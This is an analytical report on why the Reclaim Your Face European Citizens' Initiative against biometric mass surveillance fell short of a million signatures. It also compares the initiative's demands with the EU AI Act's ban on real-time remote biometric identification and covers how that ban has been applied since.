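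The European Commission compared signatures with population for initiatives that used its central system between January 2020 and May 2023. The nine countries that ask for an address and date of birth are all among the eleven with the most signatures per head. The other two, Malta and Slovenia, ask for an identity number. So do Poland and Czechia, which come last, with signatures equal to 0.04 per cent of their populations, against 0.55 per cent in Germany.

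These countries also differ in income, trust in the EU and the choice of campaigns, so the identity number requirement may not be the cause. But the pattern is strong enough to take the requirement seriously as a possible cause. It would have hurt Reclaim Your Face in Italy, Portugal and Czechia, where its partners were active and signatories needed such a number.

Right to Cure had to ask for the same data, so the requirement can explain the gap between the two campaigns only if supporters of Reclaim Your Face were more reluctant to provide it. That is plausible for people worried about surveillance, but nobody measured it. Reclaim Your Face's separate signature website could have helped or hurt the count. Privacy-minded supporters may have preferred it, but most users of the central system found it reassuring that the Commission held their data. Two of the five initiatives that passed a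 million signatures between January 2020 and November 2023 used a separate website, so using one did not rule out success.

### Money

The €46,786 that the campaign declared may understate its cost. The last payment Reclaim Your Face lists is dated 1 August 2021, so the sum includes nothing for the final twelve months, when the organisers trained their volunteers.

Many large initiatives declared over €100,000, but the relationship between money and signatures is loose:

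| Initiative | Declared funding | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Start Unconditional Basic Incomes | €13,000 | 276,000 |
| Stop Finning | €17,360 | 1,120,000 |
| Right to Cure | €36,516 | 254,000 |
| Reclaim Your Face | €46,786 | 78,000 |
| HouseEurope | €285,000 | 83,000 |
| End the Slaughter Age | €565,202 | 845,000 |
| Good Clothes, Fair Pay | €730,516 | 216,000 |
| Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics | €2,160,615 | 1,218,000 |

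The funding figures come from the Commission, and the rounded signature totals come from citizens-initiative.eu. The totals for Stop Finning and Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics are verified.

Lack of money is a weak explanation for the shortfall on its own. "Start Unconditional Basic Incomes", which closed five weeks before Reclaim Your Face, collected more than three times as many signatures with less than a third of the money. "HouseEurope", a campaign for renovating buildings, declared six times as much funding as Reclaim Your Face but collected barely more signatures. Lack of money mattered mainly because Reclaim Your Face had no popular platform, famous supporters or well-known brands to give it free publicity, and could not afford to buy any.

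### The pandemic

COVID-19 made street collection harder, and the campaign could not hold many events until 2022. But across all initiatives, organisers collected over 90 per cent of their signatures online between 2020 and late 2023. If Reclaim Your Face had lost a tenth of its potential total because it could not use paper, the loss would have been fewer than 9,000 signatures. The true loss could be larger, since lockdowns raised the online share by pushing every campaign online, but it would have to be more than a hundred times larger to account for the shortfall.

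The timing also counts against this explanation. The campaign collected signatures fastest in early 2021, when much of Europe was under lockdown, and did not speed up after restrictions eased. "Stop Finning", a campaign against the trade in shark fins, collected its 1.1 million signatures by the end of January 2022, under much the same conditions. The pandemic may have done more damage by taking up public attention. The Commission found that the pandemic had hampered its efforts to publicise ECIs in 2020 and 2021, as the war in Ukraine did in 2022.

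### Dependence on Germany

The concentration of support in Germany is the least convincing explanation for the shortfall. Germans gave about 38 per cent of the signatures, twice their share of the EU's population, but they also gave about 34 per cent of the verified signatures for the nine initiatives that had succeeded by May 2023.

A more even spread of signatures across countries would have helped the campaign meet the national thresholds, but not reach one million signatures. The campaign also did poorly in Germany compared with successful initiatives. The 14 that had succeeded by February 2026 collected an average of about 355,000 signatures there, nearly twelve times as many as Reclaim Your Face.

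## What followed without the million signatures

### The legal effect

Reclaim Your Face collected 78,092 signatures, short of the required million, so the Commission had no duty to meet the organisers or reply to them, and Parliament held no hearing. Under the European Union's ECI regulation, the legal effect would have been the same with 900,000 signatures.

Despite the shortfall, the Commission could still propose a ban on its own initiative, and the organisers could have asked it to register the same request again. They chose instead to concentrate on the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council were still negotiating.

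The organisers had deleted all the signatures by 25 April 2023, when Reclaim Your Face last updated its privacy policy, so they met the early May deadline. They kept the email addresses of people who had agreed to receive news, and will hold them until those people unsubscribe. The ECI regulation requires organisers to destroy email addresses collected alongside signatures within twelve months of the end of collection, which for this initiative meant by 1 August 2023. EDRi treats its subscribers as having also agreed to hear about other campaigns, and it is unclear whether EDRi thinks the August deadline applies to their addresses.

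### The organisers' case for political success

On closing day, Reclaim Your Face argued that the initiative had achieved a great deal without the million signatures. Its main evidence at EU level was four events, shown here with the approximate number of signatures at the time:

| Date | Event | Signatures by then |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission's AI Act proposal includes a partial ban | over 43,500 |
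| June 2021 | The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board call for a ban | about 54,000 |
| October 2021 | Parliament adopts a non-binding resolution calling for a ban | 54,000 to 65,000 |
| May 2022 | Both lead members of Parliament on the AI Act support a ban | 65,000 to 78,000 |

The campaign also listed national successes. Germany's new government promised in November 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public, and Portugal's government withdrew a bill on video surveillance and facial recognition. The Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition, €20 million after complaints by coalition members and others.

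The campaign's boldest claim was that Reclaim Your Face was the "most politically powerful ECI ever". It attributed the phrase to an "insider" in the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, but gave no name or reasoning. In December 2021, EDRi had used a more cautious version, "perhaps the most politically powerful", without identifying a source. The claim is very weakly supported because the praise is anonymous and was published by the campaign itself.

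### Other causes

All four EU events came after the signature drive began, but the Commission had started working on AI legislation long before it. Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, published when the campaign launched in November 2020, reports that the EU was already moving towards new rules.

Even so, the Commission went from favouring treating remote biometric identification as high-risk in 2020 to proposing a ban on some uses by April 2021. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022) presents this change as a direct result of civil society's work. The timing is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

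The organisers' account suggests that signatures were not the main means of influence. The organisers told members of Parliament about the initiative before April 2021, and those members then asked the Commission to include a ban. Registration as an ECI probably helped to start these conversations. The number of signatures can hardly have compelled the Commission to act, because the campaign had less than 5 per cent of the million when the Commission published its proposal.

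The data protection bodies had reasons to act apart from the initiative. Their job includes advising on laws that affect personal data, and the Italian authority had intervened in Como before the initiative existed. EUobserver reported that Parliament's October 2021 resolution followed repeated warnings from EU privacy watchdogs, the United Nations and several NGOs. According to Engadget's *European Parliament calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces*, the members cited evidence that identification systems make more errors with ethnic minorities, women and older people. They also wanted to ban private facial recognition databases and predictive policing based on behavioural data.

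The support in May 2022 is easier to link to the coalition, though again through its lobbying. Coalition members had met the members of Parliament responsible for the AI Act. Statewatch's *EU* (2022) reproduces an open letter that 53 organisations sent to Parliament on 10 May. The two lead members were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. In September, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban*, Benifei backed the most comprehensive form of the ban and Tudorache supported all but one of the campaign's demands.

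Tudorache had opposed a ban earlier that year. He explained to Politico that exemptions for the police would be very difficult to control, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. This was close to the campaign's argument, but the article does not report that he credited the campaign or mentioned the initiative.

### Who credits the campaign

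Several politicians have praised the campaign or EDRi, but the accounts come mostly from EDRi and one of its funders:

- **Benifei:** The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) says that he publicly recognised the role of Reclaim Your Face and a similar campaign by Access Now in bringing facial recognition into the AI Act negotiations. The fund finances both organisations and compiled the report from what its grantees had told it.
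- **The Renew group:** EDRi's *Annual Report* for 2022 says that the group recognised campaigning by NGOs as helping to secure a "change of mood" on facial recognition.
- **Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament:** She praised Reclaim Your Face at EDRi's anniversary event in March 2023, according to EDRi's *A collective project* (2023).
- **Vestager:** At the same event, she credited EDRi with contributing to the AI Act and other laws, but her reported remarks do not mention the initiative.

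This is reasonable evidence that lawmakers knew the campaign and some valued it. It is not an independent evaluation, and none of these politicians is reported as saying that the signatures changed their mind.

Other successes also appear not to have depended on the signatures. The Clearview AI fines followed legal complaints, which need no petition. Serbians could not sign the initiative, but in September 2021 their government withdrew a draft law that would have legalised biometric surveillance, after a long campaign by SHARE Foundation. EDRi credits its member epicenter.works with persuading the Austrian government to adopt almost all of EDRi's position on the ban.

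In June 2023, after signature collection had ended, the campaign presented lawmakers with the support of over 250,000 people, according to EDRi. Even if that figure includes everyone who signed the ECI, about 172,000 must have expressed their support in some other way. Parliament then voted for a total ban on live facial recognition in public spaces (EDRi, *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, 2023).

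The coalition's lobbying probably had some influence on the AI Act, but the signatures added little. The initiative may have had a larger indirect effect by giving 76 organisations a shared project and a reason to approach politicians, but that effect is hard to separate from the rest of their work.

### What the AI Act bans

In negotiations with Parliament, some national governments wanted more exceptions for the police, and the December 2023 deal departed from Parliament's total ban, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) concludes that the law "falls far short" of the ban the campaign had requested.

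The initiative's text, as the European Commission registered it, made no distinction between live and recorded footage or between public and private users. The AI Act treats them differently:

| Issue | The initiative's demand | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public spaces | Ban | Ban with three exceptions |
| Retrospective identification by police | Ban if indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted | High-risk but allowed under conditions |
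| Identification by private users | Same ban as for public bodies | High-risk; the GDPR also applies |
| Development of the technology | Covered by the ban | The ban on live identification covers only its use |
| Online spaces | Included | The ban on live identification covers physical spaces only; a separate ban covers scraping facial images to build databases |
| Emotion recognition | Opposed in the annex | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |

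The main ban is in Article 5(1)(h). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies only if a system meets four conditions. The system must identify people remotely, meaning without their active involvement and typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It must also work in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. Adding a short artificial delay does not exempt a system.

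National law can allow the police to use live identification for three purposes:

1. to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. to find or identify someone suspected of an offence on the Act's list that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

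The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

EDRi fears that these exceptions will legitimise live facial recognition, which it says no EU country had explicitly allowed before. The Future of Privacy Forum emphasises the safeguards and considers the exceptions narrow. Zulehner (2024) finds that limited scope and broad exemptions make the ban less strict than it first appears, but still regards the Act as a substantive framework. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) is more critical and argues that the Act still allows broad use.

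The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to use them. Without such a law, the ban on live police use is complete. Countries can also adopt stricter rules, including a full ban on both live and retrospective identification. EDRi saw signs of support for this in Austria and Germany.

Sources disagree on whether the AI Act bars private companies from using remote biometric identification. EDRi maintains that the Act already prohibits its use by anyone other than the police. The Future of Privacy Forum and *EU AI Act*, a guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, instead classify such uses as high-risk. Their reading fits the text better, because Article 5, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, leaves the GDPR's rules in place for purposes other than law enforcement. Companies therefore still face the GDPR's general prohibition, but they also keep the exceptions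 that the organisers had considered too broad.

The Act requires authorisation and a specific target for retrospective identification. A police force could search recorded footage for a named suspect, but not identify everyone who appears in it. This overlaps with the initiative's demand, which targeted indiscriminate and arbitrary use, but the campaign had wanted a prohibition, while the Act provides a procedure for lawful use.

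### The ban in practice

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to myctrl.tools' compliance guide *Real-time Remote Biometric ID Prohibited*. The Commission has also issued guidelines on interpreting it. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, draws on them and gives the example of police installing mobile facial recognition cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people. A shop that uses similar technology on its own behalf to detect crime falls outside the ban, because the guidelines treat this as a high-risk use.

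The ban has had at least one practical result where the campaign was active. Czech police switched off the facial recognition cameras at Prague airport because of the AI Act, EDRi reported in October 2025. Iuridicum Remedium had criticised the cameras for years. In Reclaim Your Face's *On the ground*, the group accuses the Czech interior ministry of trying to circumvent the Act by proposing to legalise biometric surveillance at airports.

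In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed three amendments without public consultation, according to the American digital rights group EFF. They allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* reports that police could use the technology even for minor offences such as jaywalking. Thousands of people joined Budapest Pride on 28 June despite the ban, and the police decided not to prosecute participants, citing legal uncertainty.

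AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the Act does not allow live identification of people for attending a banned march. But a Commission spokesperson said the legality of the Hungarian rules under the Act would depend on whether the police used live or retrospective identification, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Benifei thought the Hungarian law appeared to enable live use and clearly fell under the ban. The initiative's wording would have made this distinction irrelevant, since identifying everyone at a peaceful march is indiscriminate whether the police do it immediately or a week later.

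ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025) reports that three civil rights groups called for infringement proceedings against Hungary before another Pride march, in Pécs. They also wanted the Commission to ask the EU's Court of Justice to suspend Hungary's rules until the court had reached a judgment on them, according to EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*. Ahead of Budapest Pride in June 2026, the Commission was still "assessing the reply provided by the Hungarian authorities", the website TrueQueer reported.

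The dispute also led to a new petition for a full ban, with EDRi among its first signatories. AlgorithmWatch and its partners collected 51,799 signatures with help from the petition platform WeAct and submitted them to the German parliament. Because it is an ordinary petition, the Commission is not obliged to reply.

Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the rules on retrospective identification. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025, and EDRi (2026) campaigned against it with billboards across Brussels. The part that amends the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification and is about sixteen months later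 than planned.

The delay does not affect the ban on live identification, but it weakens EDRi's 2024 argument that police could not use retrospective identification until their country's law met the AI Act's conditions. Those conditions will not apply until December 2027. Until then, the main EU limit on police use of retrospective identification is the Law Enforcement Directive, whose exceptions were one of the organisers' reasons for starting the initiative.
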